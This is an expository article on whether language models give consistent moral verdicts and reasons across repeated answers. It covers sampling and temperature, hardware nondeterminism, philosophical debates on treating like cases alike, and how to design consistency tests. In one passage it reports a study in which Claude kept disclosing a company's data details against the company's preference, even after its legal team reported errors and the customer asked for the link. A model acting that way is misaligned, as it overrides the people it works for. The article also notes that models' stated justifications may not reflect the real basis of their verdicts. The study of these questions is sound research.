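# Consistency of moral verdicts and reasons across repeated language-model answers

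## Why the same moral question gets different answers

Many people ask chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for moral advice. The large language models that generate these chatbots' answers can respond differently when asked the same moral question twice. The verdict, the rationale or both may change. The verdict is the model's conclusion about the case, such as "permissible" or "you were at fault", and the rationale consists of the reasons it states for that verdict. Researchers study these changes under the name "moral consistency".

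In December 2022, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked it whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five (*ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, 2023). They started a new conversation each time and varied the wording a little. ChatGPT argued for the sacrifice in some conversations and against it in others, with well-phrased reasons either way.

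They then tested whether such advice influences people's judgments. They gave 1,851 US residents each one version of the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the "switch" version, a bystander can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. In the "bridge" version, the only way to stop it is to push a large stranger into its path. Before judging, each participant read one of six saved ChatGPT answers, three for the sacrifice and three against, labeled as coming from either ChatGPT or an unnamed moral advisor. The two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two labels and three versions of each answer made 24 conditions.

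In both dilemmas, participants found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it, and in the bridge dilemma the majority judgment changed with the advice. Naming ChatGPT as the source made little difference, although in the bridge dilemma the gap between the two source labels only just missed significance (p = 0.054). Asked afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have judged the same way without the advice, but the judgments they believed they would have made still followed the advice they had read. The analysis covers only the 767 people (41%) who could correctly name both the source and the direction of the advice. Krügel and colleagues preregistered that filter, but it selects attentive readers, and the effect on everyone else may well be smaller.

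The study is weaker evidence about ChatGPT itself, because both the wording and the model's random sampling varied between conversations, and the design can't separate their effects. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025) later ran a cleaner test in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, sending one identical trolley prompt 1,000 times to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. It answered yes to pulling the lever in 41.5% of runs and no in 30.7%, evaded the question in 26.1%, and refused to answer in the rest. At those rates, two users who type exactly the same words have about a one-in-four chance of getting opposite advice.

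The same model never answered yes to pushing the man off the bridge. OpenAI's o1-mini, which generates intermediate reasoning before it answers, answered yes to pulling the lever 99.2% of the time, but its answers on the bridge were 40.1% yes, 19.4% no, and the rest evasions or refusals. Consistency therefore depends on the combination of model and question, and a model's consistency on one dilemma is poor evidence of its consistency on another.

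### How a model produces an answer

A model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. From the text so far it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the score of token $i$, and $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of token is. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) explains that the term "temperature" comes from a formal analogy with statistical mechanics. The software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the procedure for the next token.

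Suppose an answer is almost certain to begin with "Yes" or "No". The probability of "Yes" then depends only on its score minus the score of "No", divided by the temperature. If "Yes" scores 2.0 and "No" scores 1.0, then at temperature 1 the probability of "Yes" is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 73.1%. The table shows this case beside one in which "Yes" leads by only 0.1.

| Temperature | P("Yes"), lead of 1.0 | Two runs differ | P("Yes"), lead of 0.1 | Two runs differ |
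|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 62.2% | 47.0% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 39.3% | 52.5% | 49.9% |
| 0.5 | 88.1% | 21.0% | 55.0% | 49.5% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 73.1% | 39.3% |

Lowering the temperature makes repeated answers more consistent when one answer is already fairly clearly the most likely. It helps much less when the leading answers are nearly equally likely, as can easily happen with a moral dilemma.

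Sampling a different token can change the rest of an answer, because the model computes each later token from the text so far. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, measured this effect in GPT-3.5. They took one finished answer, went back to each position in it, substituted the other tokens that had at least a 5% chance of appearing there, and had the model complete each altered text 30 times. At some positions, which they call forking tokens, the swap changed the final answer, though at most positions one would expect it to change only the phrasing. In one trivia question, the model was most likely to give the correct answer, the actress Robin Tunney, until it had to name an actress born on a certain date. Once it had written "Mia", nearly every continuation ended with the wrong answer, Mia Sara. Some forking tokens were as ordinary as an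 opening parenthesis.

None of the seven tasks was a moral one, and forks were not universal. The method found abrupt shifts in 63% of the items in one letter puzzle and in none of the coin-flip items. Still, the mechanism plausibly applies to moral answers. An answer that opens with "Yes" tends to continue with reasons in favor. If the model explains itself first, the fork may come earlier, where the text mentions either the five lives or the wrong of using a person as a means. Bigelow and colleagues contrast this with human speech. Someone who means to say that Billy woke up in a hotel, but says "hole" by mistake, is unlikely to change the story to fit the slip, whereas a language model might. They allow that hidden reasoning before the answer could change this. It could also just move the fork into the reasoning.

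### Variation at temperature 0

At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always picks the highest-scoring token instead of drawing one at random. This is called greedy decoding. In theory, it gives the same text for the same prompt every time, and many people who test models rely on that.

Hosted models can vary in their answers to the same prompt even at settings meant to make their output repeatable. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times each on eight multiple-choice tasks, with temperature 0 and a fixed random seed. Accuracy on a single task differed by up to 15% between the best and worst runs. On European history questions, with worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4o chose the same option in all ten runs for 81.2% of the questions but produced the same text in all ten for only 9.1%.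 Longer outputs tended to be less stable. When Atil and colleagues ran a small Llama model on their own machines, without the usual speed optimizations, its output repeated exactly, which suggests that the variation comes from how companies serve the models rather than from the models themselves.

The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store these numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can alter the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ comes out as 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ comes out as 0.1. Such errors are usually tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) show "know" leading "have" by 49.75% to 43.91% on one hardware set-up, and "have" leading by 46.65% to 46.64% on another. Greedy decoding therefore chose a different word on each,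 and the texts diverged. Across twelve set-ups, the accuracy of one small reasoning model on competition mathematics had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Higher-precision arithmetic removed nearly all of this variation. Changing the format of the stored numbers can be enough to change the output. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small model reproduced its own outputs perfectly within one 16-bit format but gave different outputs in another.

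The order of addition can change between two identical requests because the service is busier at some times than at others. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains that servers group many users' requests into batches. The size of a batch depends on how many people are using the service, and it changes how the chip splits up its sums, so one user's answer depends on how many others are online. Yuan and colleagues instead point to parallel threads that finish in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines' explanation is more convincing, because a server that processes exactly the same set of requests twice gets exactly the same numbers.

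Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". After the engineers rewrote the arithmetic so that batch size no longer affected it, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate trial, the fix increased the time a job took from 26 seconds to 42.

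Someone testing a model through a company's interface usually cannot apply such a fix. In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) set the temperature to 0 and fixed the seeds when they tested 2026 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI on moral dilemmas, but they still warn that the services are not entirely deterministic. Even on a fully deterministic service, a single run at temperature 0 would not show how close the call was, because it returns "Yes" whether that answer was much more likely than the alternative or only slightly more likely.

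### Chance, wording and protocol

Krügel and colleagues' design mixed two sources of variation and did not examine a third. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) separate all three, using personal conflicts that people had posted to the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?".

When the prompt stays the same, differences between answers come from chance. Resampling measures this variation by giving the same model exactly the same prompt again in a fresh session, as in the 1,000 trolley runs.

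A model can answer differently when someone rewords a case while trying to keep every morally relevant fact the same. Such a rewrite is called a variant. This sensitivity to wording arises because different words produce different scores, and even a small change in the scores can matter. Suppose a rewording turns the 0.1 lead for "Yes" in the table's close call into a 0.1 lead for "No". At temperature 1, the probability of "Yes" falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%, but at temperature 0 the verdict goes from "Yes" every time to "No" every time. Removing chance can therefore make the same model look more sensitive to wording.

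In one of the Reddit cases, a slight edit changed the majority verdict. A man had questioned his girlfriend's wish for caffeinated tea because caffeine tends to make her very anxious. Three of four models found nobody at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question, whether he was in the wrong, with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. The new sentence arguably reveals something about his attitude that a fair judge might take into account, so the two versions may not be morally alike.

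Protocol is how the tester asks the question, as distinct from the case itself. A prompt can ask for the verdict before or after the explanation. It can put the instructions in the user's message or in the system message, which holds the chatbot operator's standing instructions. It can also omit the instructions and leave the form of the response open, in which case the models often gave practical advice and no verdict. The order matters for the same reason forking tokens do. When the verdict comes first, it is fixed before the model has written any reasons, whereas a verdict that comes last has to follow from an explanation that may already favor one side. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's results, changing the protocol changed verdicts more than any rewording did.

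Chance affects every comparison, including those meant to measure the effect of wording or protocol. If a tester runs two versions of a case once each and gets different verdicts, the tester can't yet tell whether the wording caused the difference.

### Verdict and rationale

A model can give the same verdict every time but for different reasons. Imagine a model that says in every run that one may pull the lever in the trolley problem. In some runs it explains that five deaths are worse than one, and in others that the bystander only redirects a threat and does not use anyone as a means. A test that records only verdicts would score this model as fully consistent. But the two reasons support different verdicts in the bridge case, where the first favors pushing the stranger and the second forbids it. Verdicts also vary while the stated reason stays the same, since "every life has equal worth"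 can introduce an argument for or against pulling the lever.

Rationales are harder to compare than verdicts because two texts can give the same reason with hardly a sentence in common. *SaGE* (Bonagiri, Vennam and colleagues, 2024), which found that GPT-3.5 contradicted itself on paraphrased questions, handles this by having a model reduce each answer to a "rule of thumb", a short general principle, and comparing those principles. Comparing texts cannot settle whether an explanation is a rationalization fitted to the verdict, a possibility Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn about. Tennant and colleagues add that a model with a plausible defense of one conclusion might have defended a different one just as readily. A good argument in a single answer cannot rule that out, so the test is whether the model still gives the same argument when an irrelevant detail changes.

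Inconsistent reasons matter to machine ethics, the field that tries to build systems whose conduct meets moral standards, because a justification was supposed to show a principle that would decide similar cases the same way. If the stated reason changes from run to run, a reader who has seen one answer cannot predict the next.

In October 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a model that passed moral judgment on any situation a user typed in. The institute had trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgments, most of them from crowdworkers and online forums. Within weeks, Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, called it an inconsistent model of normative ethics, that is, of what people ought to do. They argued that conflicting judgments are acceptable in a survey of opinion but not in a system that issues verdicts.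 Averaging the judgments does not solve this. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight lands near the truth because the ox has a definite weight, but they saw no such single, checkable answer in morality. They based this argument on the training data rather than on tests of the output, and a model trained on conflicting judgments might still, in principle, apply the majority view quite steadily.

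*Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) tested whether Delphi's moral verdicts were consistent. Delphi rejected the claim that following a society's traditions is never wrong, but it also rejected the claim that following them may be wrong. It fully endorsed the claim that acting in accordance with the scriptures can never be wrong, but scored only 3.5 out of 10 on the same claim about religious tradition. The paper also counts it as inconsistent that Delphi rejected harming some people for a greater good but approved of diverting the trolley. This example is less convincing, because Delphi also rejected pushing the man off the bridge, and many philosophers defend diverting the trolley while opposing the push.

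Fraser and colleagues grant that people are also inconsistent, for reasons such as emotion or self-interest, but they doubt that these reasons can excuse a program. They quote the line "An algorithm isn't a person, it's a policy" from a critic of the Moral Machine, a project that polled the public on whom a self-driving car should spare.

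## Deciding which cases are alike and what must stay the same

Fraser and colleagues could call Delphi inconsistent only because they had a view about which of its verdicts should have matched. It is inconsistent to approve of diverting the trolley and condemn pushing the man if the two acts are alike in every way that matters morally, but not otherwise. Anyone who tests a model for consistency has to decide which cases are alike, and philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about how to do that.

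### "Treat like cases alike"

Schauer's *On Treating Unlike Cases Alike* traces the demand to treat like cases alike to Aristotle's discussion of justice in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Aristotle cared mainly about proportion, according to *Constitutional Law and Equality*, a chapter in a companion to legal philosophy. If one worker has done twice as much as another, proportional treatment means paying that worker twice as much.

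The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, in *The Concept of Law* (1961), divided the idea of justice into a constant precept, to treat like cases alike and different cases differently, and a varying standard that determines which cases count as alike for a given purpose. He compared this to the word "tall", whose standard also varies, so that a tall child may be no taller than a short man.

R. M. Hare built a similar demand into the meaning of moral words. Someone who judges an act wrong must judge any other act with the same relevant features wrong too, much as someone who calls an object red must call anything of the same color red. Hare called this universalizability. In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), he illustrated it with a chain of debts. A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If B says he ought to have A locked up, he must accept that C ought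 to have B locked up, unless he can name a relevant difference. He can't cite the fact that he would be the one in prison, because a universal principle can't mention particular people. He could say that A gambled the money away while B lost his through illness, provided he would excuse every debtor who lost money that way. Hare's requirement allows very detailed principles, so it rules out less than one might expect.

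Westen, a law professor, argued in 1982 that the like-cases principle is empty because applying it requires an outside value to determine which people and which treatments are alike, and anyone who has that value no longer needs the principle. Suppose a hospital's rule is to put every broken leg in a cast. The second patient with a broken leg gets a cast because of the rule, and comparing her with the first patient adds nothing. Hans Kelsen had already reduced the principle to a demand that officials apply the law as it stands, just or unjust, and Kenneth Winston had criticized it in a 1974 article.

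Defenders replied that the principle can be insufficient by itself but still meaningful, since people need it to see that a difference in treatment calls for a justification. Peters agrees with Westen that the traditional principle is a tautology, but identifies a version that is not, in which one person's treatment is itself a reason to treat a similar person the same way. The two versions give different results after a mistake. If a judge gives one of two equally guilty twins probation and then decides that this was too lenient, the sentencing standard alone favors prison for the other twin. On Peters's version, the first twin's probation gives the judge some reason to repeat it. For a language model, this version would make a bad answer to one user a reason to give the next user the same bad answer, which few people would want when much is at stake. The idea may suit courts better. *Precedent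 and Fairness* defends a reading on which fairness does require like treatment, as part of an argument that a court should follow its own precedents even when it believes it decided them wrongly.

In *Should Like Cases be Decided Alike?*, Johnson and Jordan (2025) give the most formal reply. They formalize the maxim and derive from it both Aristotle's proportionality and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's principle of integrity, roughly the idea that judges should treat the law as one coherent set of principles. The maxim therefore has content, but it determines the outcome of far more cases than its supporters would want, and in ways that most philosophers and legal theorists would reject.

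Westen's objection holds for anyone designing a test, whatever the principle is worth in theory. A consistency score depends on which features the tester has already decided are relevant, and that decision is a moral judgment. Two testers who choose different features can score the same answers differently, even if both calculate correctly.

### When the reasons do not settle the case

Marmor (2004) argues in *Should Like Cases Be Treated Alike?* that the principle of treating like cases alike matters in court only when the reasons leave a decision open. When the reasons settle two similar cases, they already produce matching decisions. His examples of open decisions are sentencing a robber when any term from 8 to 12 years would be proportionate, choosing between economic efficiency and environmental protection when neither option is better overall, and applying a vague word to a borderline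 case, such as whether a teacher who exaggerates a troubled student's talents is being "dishonest". A second court that decides such a case differently is neither mistaken nor incoherent, since coherence requires applying reasons consistently and the reasons allowed both decisions.

Marmor finds two arguments for uniformity even here, but thinks neither is strong in general. Matching decisions reassure people that the judge isn't biased, but published reasons and appeals probably do this better, and a biased judge can always find some difference between two cases. Matching decisions also make the law predictable, which is valuable for taxes, because people plan around them, but much less so for the exact length of a prison sentence. Predictability also has a drawback, because courts that decide differently can learn from the results and can serve populations with different preferences.

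These advantages mostly don't carry over to a model whose answers vary by chance. Marmor notes that judicial experiments are pointless unless somebody monitors their effects, and random variation doesn't match answers to the people who would prefer them. (Whether chance might still be a fair way to settle an open case is a separate question.) But his distinction matters for interpreting a test. If a model gives opposite verdicts on a case that the reasons settle, at least one verdict is wrong, but if the reasons don't settle the case, possibly neither is wrong, and any fault may lie in presenting a close call as a clear one.

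### Reasoning from case to case

People can compare cases without first agreeing on a principle, through what Richmond Campbell and Victor Kumar described in 2012 as "moral consistency reasoning". Someone notices that they judge two cases differently, looks for a morally relevant difference, and revises one of the judgments if they find none. Peter Singer's argument about aid works this way. Most people think it is wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save their clothes, but acceptable to keep about as much money as the clothes cost when it could save a child abroad. A reader who finds no relevant difference has to change one of those judgments.

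Kumar and May, in *Moral Reasoning and Moral Progress*, count this among three kinds of reasoning that can improve people's attitudes. Rehren and Blunden (2024), in *Let's not get ahead of ourselves*, reply that nobody knows whether moral reasoning causes moral progress. A tester doesn't need to settle that question, but the method can only show that two judgments conflict, not which one to give up. For example, a model could become consistent about Singer's pair of cases by approving of letting the child in the pond drown.

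Jonathan Dancy's particularism makes it harder to say when two cases are alike. Dancy denies that moral thought depends on a supply of principles, because a feature that counts in favor of an act in one case may count for nothing in another. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but Dancy thinks there is no reason to do so if the lender stole it from a library. In *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) he separates the considerations that favor an act from the conditions that allow them to do so. Having promised to do something favors doing it. The absence of threats is not a further reason to keep the promise, but if the promise had been extracted by threats, there would be no reason to keep it. Particularism doesn't excuse opposite verdicts on the same case, but it does mean that a tester who has preserved every stated reason may still have changed a condition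 that one of those reasons depends on.

A moral dilemma can also be mistaken for inconsistency. Ruth Barcan Marcus's *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency* (1980) illustrates this with a card game in which two players each turn up a card. Black beats red, and a higher card beats a lower one. If one player turns up a red ace and the other a black two, each card beats the other. Marcus still called the rules consistent, because they could all be obeyed in some possible circumstances, such as a shuffle in which no such pair comes up. In the same way, "keep your promises" and "help your family" are consistent principles, even though someone may be unable to follow both in a particular situation. A model that finds something wrong with either choice hasn't contradicted itself. But if the test allows only "right" or "wrong" as answers, the same assessment could produce opposite verdicts in different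 runs.

### Five things that could stay the same

Suppose Ana has promised to visit her friend Ben on Saturday. That morning her sister, who has to work, loses her babysitter and asks Ana to look after the children. Ana texts Ben that she can't come and goes to her sister's. A tester asks a model whether this was permissible, then asks again in the same words or with a variant. The table lists five things the tester could require to stay the same, and what can still change when they do.

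| Requirement | Answers that pass | What can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | Both say "permissible" | The rationale: her sister's need in one answer, Ben's likely consent in the other |
| Same rationale | Both discuss her sister's need | The verdict: the need outweighs the promise in one answer and falls short in the other |
| Same principle | Both accept that a greater need overrides a promise | Which needs count as greater |
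| Same weighting | Both put the childcare ahead of the visit | Why the promise mattered: Ben's feelings in one answer, trust in the other |
| Same distribution | 70% of many runs say "permissible" for each wording | The verdict that a particular user gets |

The two reasons for pulling the lever supported different verdicts in the bridge case, and a contrast case can expose the same kind of difference here. A contrast case changes one morally relevant fact, so the verdict may rightly change too. Suppose Ben tells Ana beforehand that he is counting on the visit and won't excuse her. The verdict "permissible" may well still hold if the model's reason was her sister's need, but it can't if the reason was that Ben wouldn't mind.

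Requiring the same principle creates a different difficulty, because a model's verdict can conflict with the principle it states. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) compares this to a person who says that minimizing harm matters most but firmly opposes gun control. Such inconsistency is hard to prove, because the person may believe that gun control doesn't reduce harm, in which case the disagreement is about facts. To test whether a model applies its own principle, a tester therefore has to specify the facts of the case. *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* (2024) requires only that the values behind an answer stay reasonably consistent across paraphrases and between multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

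The distribution of verdicts is the hardest of the five to judge from single answers. If the verdict is "permissible" in 70% of runs for both wordings, rewording has had no effect, yet one run of each wording will give different verdicts 42% of the time. If rewording lowers the share from 95% to 55%, "permissible" is still the most common verdict, so comparing only the most common verdicts would miss a large change.

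Which requirement to impose depends on what the model is for. Someone who asks for advice may act on either the verdict or the rationale, so the consistency of both matters. A company whose model approves or rejects requests should at least want stable verdicts. For a true variant, the same distribution of answers is a reasonable minimum, but it is not enough if individuals need to get the same verdict.

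### Is consistency what a model should aim for?

Researchers disagree about how much consistency to ask of a language model. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, a paper for the 2026 AAAI conference, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as crowdworkers' opinions, and 28 assessed consistency across similar scenarios or repeated questions. Snoswell and colleagues want fewer comparisons with reference standards, arguing that reasonable people disagree on most moral problems above a certain complexity, so there is no agreed set of correct answers.

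Snoswell and colleagues would hold a model to the standards that people in a pluralistic society hold each other to: its verdicts should fall within an acceptable range, it should give adequate reasons for them, it should be consistent across morally similar situations, and its mistakes should be reasonable. Consistency alone isn't enough, because a model that condemned Ana and everyone else who ever broke a promise would be consistent but unreasonable. They call the question of an acceptable range "still untouched", which seems at odds with their own count of ten papers that assess whether verdicts are reasonable. More strikingly, they found that none of the 69 papers investigated whether the model's stated justification was really the basis for its verdict.

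In *Why LLMs Should Be Reasonably Morally Inconsistent*, a position paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Stenseke, Kierans and colleagues distinguish six notions of moral consistency and argue that inconsistency of each kind is sometimes justified and desirable. They see consistency as a norm that other considerations can override, provided the model has a recognizable moral or contextual reason for departing from it and makes that reason transparent. They think benchmarks that treat consistency as an unqualified good are misguided and may do harm.

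That is a valid objection to tests that penalize every change of verdict, but it does much less to justify GPT-4o's opposite answers across 1,000 identical trolley prompts. Sampling a different token isn't a moral or contextual reason to change a verdict, and an answer that gives a reason only for its own verdict doesn't explain why another run reached the opposite one.

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) doubts that moral truths fit together well enough for a model to work out missing ones from those it has. He distinguishes consistency, the absence of contradictions, from coherence, in which truths support one another so that some can be inferred from others. Geography is coherent in this sense, since a model could in principle infer that San Francisco is west of New York from the fact that New York is east of San Francisco. Value pluralists, who think there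 are several basic values that can conflict, argue that morality is largely unlike this. Someone may know that a medical emergency excuses breaking a promise and that an invitation to a better party doesn't, and still be unable to infer whether lacking a babysitter does.

Queloz concludes that moral questions will be harder for models to get right, and that people should rely less on models for practical decisions. If he is right, a tester can't assume that one principle should explain all of a model's good verdicts. But his argument is about how different cases relate to each other, so it doesn't justify a model changing its verdict on Ana when only the phrasing has changed.

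On the other side are researchers who think a model must be coherent before anyone can align it, that is, make it act on the right values, whatever those are. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, argue that every proposed target for alignment presupposes a coherent policy. By a policy they mean a mapping from situations to verdicts. It is coherent if the verdict stays the same while the morally relevant features do, and responds when they change. They propose four conditions:

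- **Verdict stability:** paraphrasing does not change how often the model gives each verdict.
- **Monotonicity:** as one relevant quantity rises, such as the amount of harm, the verdict may switch but may not swing back and forth.
- **Decisiveness:** the model doesn't split its verdicts evenly between runs. Consistently waiting for a human counts as decisive.
- **Pareto viability:** when everyone affected prefers one option and every relevant authority permits it, the model chooses that option.

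None of the nine models Libert and colleagues tested met all four conditions across three simulated jobs. One job was to answer a prospective customer's question about a financial company's data policy, when the company preferred a link to the policy over a direct answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 disclosed the details nearly every time, while Kimi K2.6 withheld them in 85–90% of runs. The two got almost the same overall score on this job, 0.81 and 0.80 out of 1, so the score does not depend on which policy is right. But Claude kept disclosing the details even after the legal team had reported errors in the internal documents and the customer had asked to read the policy online. A model can thus be so firm that it fails to respond to relevant facts, and Libert and colleagues warn that training on their score might produce models that follow rules rigidly.

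Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, make a similar argument about trust. If an agent's choice in one situation doesn't help predict its choice in a related one, nobody can rely on it outside the situations it was trained for. They call coherence "probably" a necessary precondition for such trust. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026), a logic-based study, adds that a model can produce plausible justifications without following any stable set of principles.

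When Libert and colleagues tested models on a scenario with an incentive for insider trading, Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every temperature from 0 to 1. A model that is inconsistent on dilemmas can evidently still be consistent where the answer is clear, and it makes sense to ask whether that consistent behavior is aligned. Libert and colleagues therefore go too far when they suggest that alignment can't currently apply in a meaningful way to agents built on language models.

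The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest, since neither supports a verdict that changes with a meaningless rewording. They disagree about close calls, where Libert and colleagues count an even split as a failure, while Marmor's argument implies that neither verdict need be a mistake. A model could avoid the problem by saying every time that Ana's case is close and giving the considerations on each side, at least where the user doesn't need a decision.

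### Telling a variant from a contrast case

All of this depends on whether a rewording has changed anything that matters. A tester can decide this as follows, before seeing any of the model's answers.

1. List the facts of the original case: what each person did, knew, intended and agreed to, how they are related, and who bears the consequences. Include background conditions, such as that nobody forced Ana to promise.
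2. Make the same list for the rewording, including what a sensible reader would infer from it. "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the sentence that turned three models against the tea drinker's boyfriend, belongs on the list as evidence of his attitude.
3. For each difference, ask whether someone could reasonably cite it as a ground for changing the verdict. "Her friend's name is Tom, not Ben" fails this test, and "Ben refused to excuse her" passes. If no difference passes, the rewording is a variant.
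4. If exactly one difference passes, it is a contrast case. Write down which way the verdict may move. If several pass, rewrite the case, because a changed verdict wouldn't show which of them caused it. If reasonable people disagree about whether a difference matters, score that pair separately.
5. Have other people repeat the comparison independently. Compare every rewording with the original, never with the previous rewording, because small changes add up.

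Ajayi and colleagues show a useful way to check contrast cases. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write "ladders", each with seven versions of a statement that varied the strength of one property. Human reviewers found 35 ladders that needed revision, some because they brought in a second value and others because only the adjectives got stronger. GPT-5.5 then compared every pair of versions in both orders, 42 comparisons per ladder, and the researchers dropped any ladder for which its answers matched the intended order less than 95% of the time. It also wrote arguments for and against the soundness of each step and ranked the seven versions from a shuffled list. Of 146 ladders, 100 remained. Because a language model used as a judge may miss the same things as the models under test, people should check at least a sample of moral cases themselves.

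Changes in point of view are harder to classify. Suppose the original begins "I promised to visit Ben" and the rewording begins "Ana promised to visit Ben". By Hare's standard this is a variant, since it can't matter morally that the person is "I". Libert and colleagues also describe such shifts as preserving content. But a first-person narrator has an interest in the outcome, and a reader may reasonably wonder what she has left out. The question may change too, because "Was I wrong?" can be a request for advice or comfort, which "Was Ana wrong?" usually isn't. To make the pair a true variant, the tester can state in both versions that everyone involved agrees on the facts, and ask for the same kind of judgment. Retelling the story from Ben's side takes more care, because Ben may not know about the babysitter, and leaving that fact out would produce a contrast case.

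The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Reasoning* entry reports that arbitrary changes in the order of presentation affect people's judgments about hypothetical cases, even among professional philosophers, and treats this as a lapse in clear thinking. A tester can still expect a model to give the same verdict when the facts of a case are reordered, but only if the new order doesn't alter the story. "Ana texted Ben and went to her sister's" suggests that she warned him before she left, while "Ana went to her sister's and texted Ben" suggests that he may have been waiting, which is a fair reason to judge her more harshly. Giving the time of each event removes the ambiguity. The order of whole cases within one conversation is a separate problem, because a model that has just judged one case may have good reason to judge the next one to match. Testing each case in a fresh session avoids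 this.

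## Designing a consistency test and scoring verdicts

The usual way to test a model's moral judgment is to survey it as one would a person. In *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (2023), Scherrer, Shi and colleagues gave 28 models 1,367 short scenarios, asked about each scenario in six ways, sampled every version several times, and measured how much the answers varied. Later researchers have reused these scenarios, known as MoralChoice, and refined the method. A full test now has seven steps: choose the cases, write variants and contrast cases, have people check them, set the protocol, sample each version many times, score the verdicts, and compare the result with the noise floor, which is how often verdicts change when the prompt stays the same.

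### Choosing the cases

MoralChoice contains 687 low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to stop for a pedestrian, and 680 high-ambiguity ones, such as whether to tell a white lie. For the low-ambiguity set, Scherrer and colleagues had GPT-4 draft 1,142 scenarios and dropped any that a majority of three annotators found ambiguous. For the high-ambiguity set, they wrote 100 scenarios themselves, used an older OpenAI model to expand the set to 2,000, and removed duplicates and incoherent texts by hand.

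A test needs both clear and contested cases. Changed verdicts on clear cases matter most, but almost any model will look consistent if the test includes only those. Contested cases produce more changes, which on Marmor's argument need not be mistakes, so it makes sense to score the two groups separately. If repeating the original prompt changes the verdict in a large share of cases, those cases are too closely balanced for a small test to detect an effect of wording.

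A consistency test should include some new cases. Libert and colleagues used an insider-trading scenario from a published paper, and the three models that refused at every temperature also refused in all 27,000 trials of reworded versions. These models may have a firm disposition against insider trading, or they may have learned to recognize that scenario, and the data can't show which. If a model is much more consistent on published cases than on new ones of similar difficulty, recognition is the more likely explanation.

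A test with few cases can't measure consistency precisely. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports that five families of models gave the same verdict on at least 9 of 10 pairs of paraphrases, but notes that the 95% intervals reach about 20 percentage points either way. Even agreement on all 10 pairs is compatible with a true rate of about 72%. If verdicts change in about 10% of cases, measuring that rate to within 5 percentage points takes about 140 cases, and measuring it to within 3 points takes about 385.

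Those numbers hold only if the cases are unrelated. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models attend to a person or animal in little danger before an object that is being ruined. In one situation, a healthy dog stands in shallow water next to an e-book reader that has just fallen in. Their 285 prompts describe only 34 situations, with changes of detail such as the dog's breed. A model tends to treat all versions of one situation alike, so Li and colleagues calculated their intervals from the 34 situations. For GLM 5.3 Flash, paraphrasing raised the share of answers that put the person or animal first by 2.1 points, with an interval from −4.8 to +9.1. Treating all 1,048 answers to each wording as independent would have overstated the precision of this estimate, making the interval less than half as wide.

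### Writing and checking the versions

A variant can change one feature or the whole text. Changing one feature at a time shows which features affect the model's answer. Libert and colleagues separately varied the company's name, the stock, the tool names, the wording and other details in the insider-trading scenario. A complete rewrite better shows how large the effect of presentation can be, but it's more likely to change the meaning by accident.

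Contrast cases are necessary because a model that gives the same answer to everything passes any test made only of variants. In one of Li and colleagues' cases, a cat jumps from a table toward thick carpet while a porcelain cup falls toward tiles. In the contrast case, the cat falls from a high balcony toward stone and the cup toward a padded box. A third version replaces the cat with a rubber ball, to check that the model can compare the physical risks when no living thing is involved. Because the contrast case changes the danger to both the cat and the cup, it can show whether the model responds to danger, but not which change it responded to.

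Combining the two kinds of change is useful because it can show whether a model reacts more to the stakes or to the phrasing. Libert and colleagues wrote five paraphrases of each scenario at each of five levels of stakes, making 25 versions per scenario.

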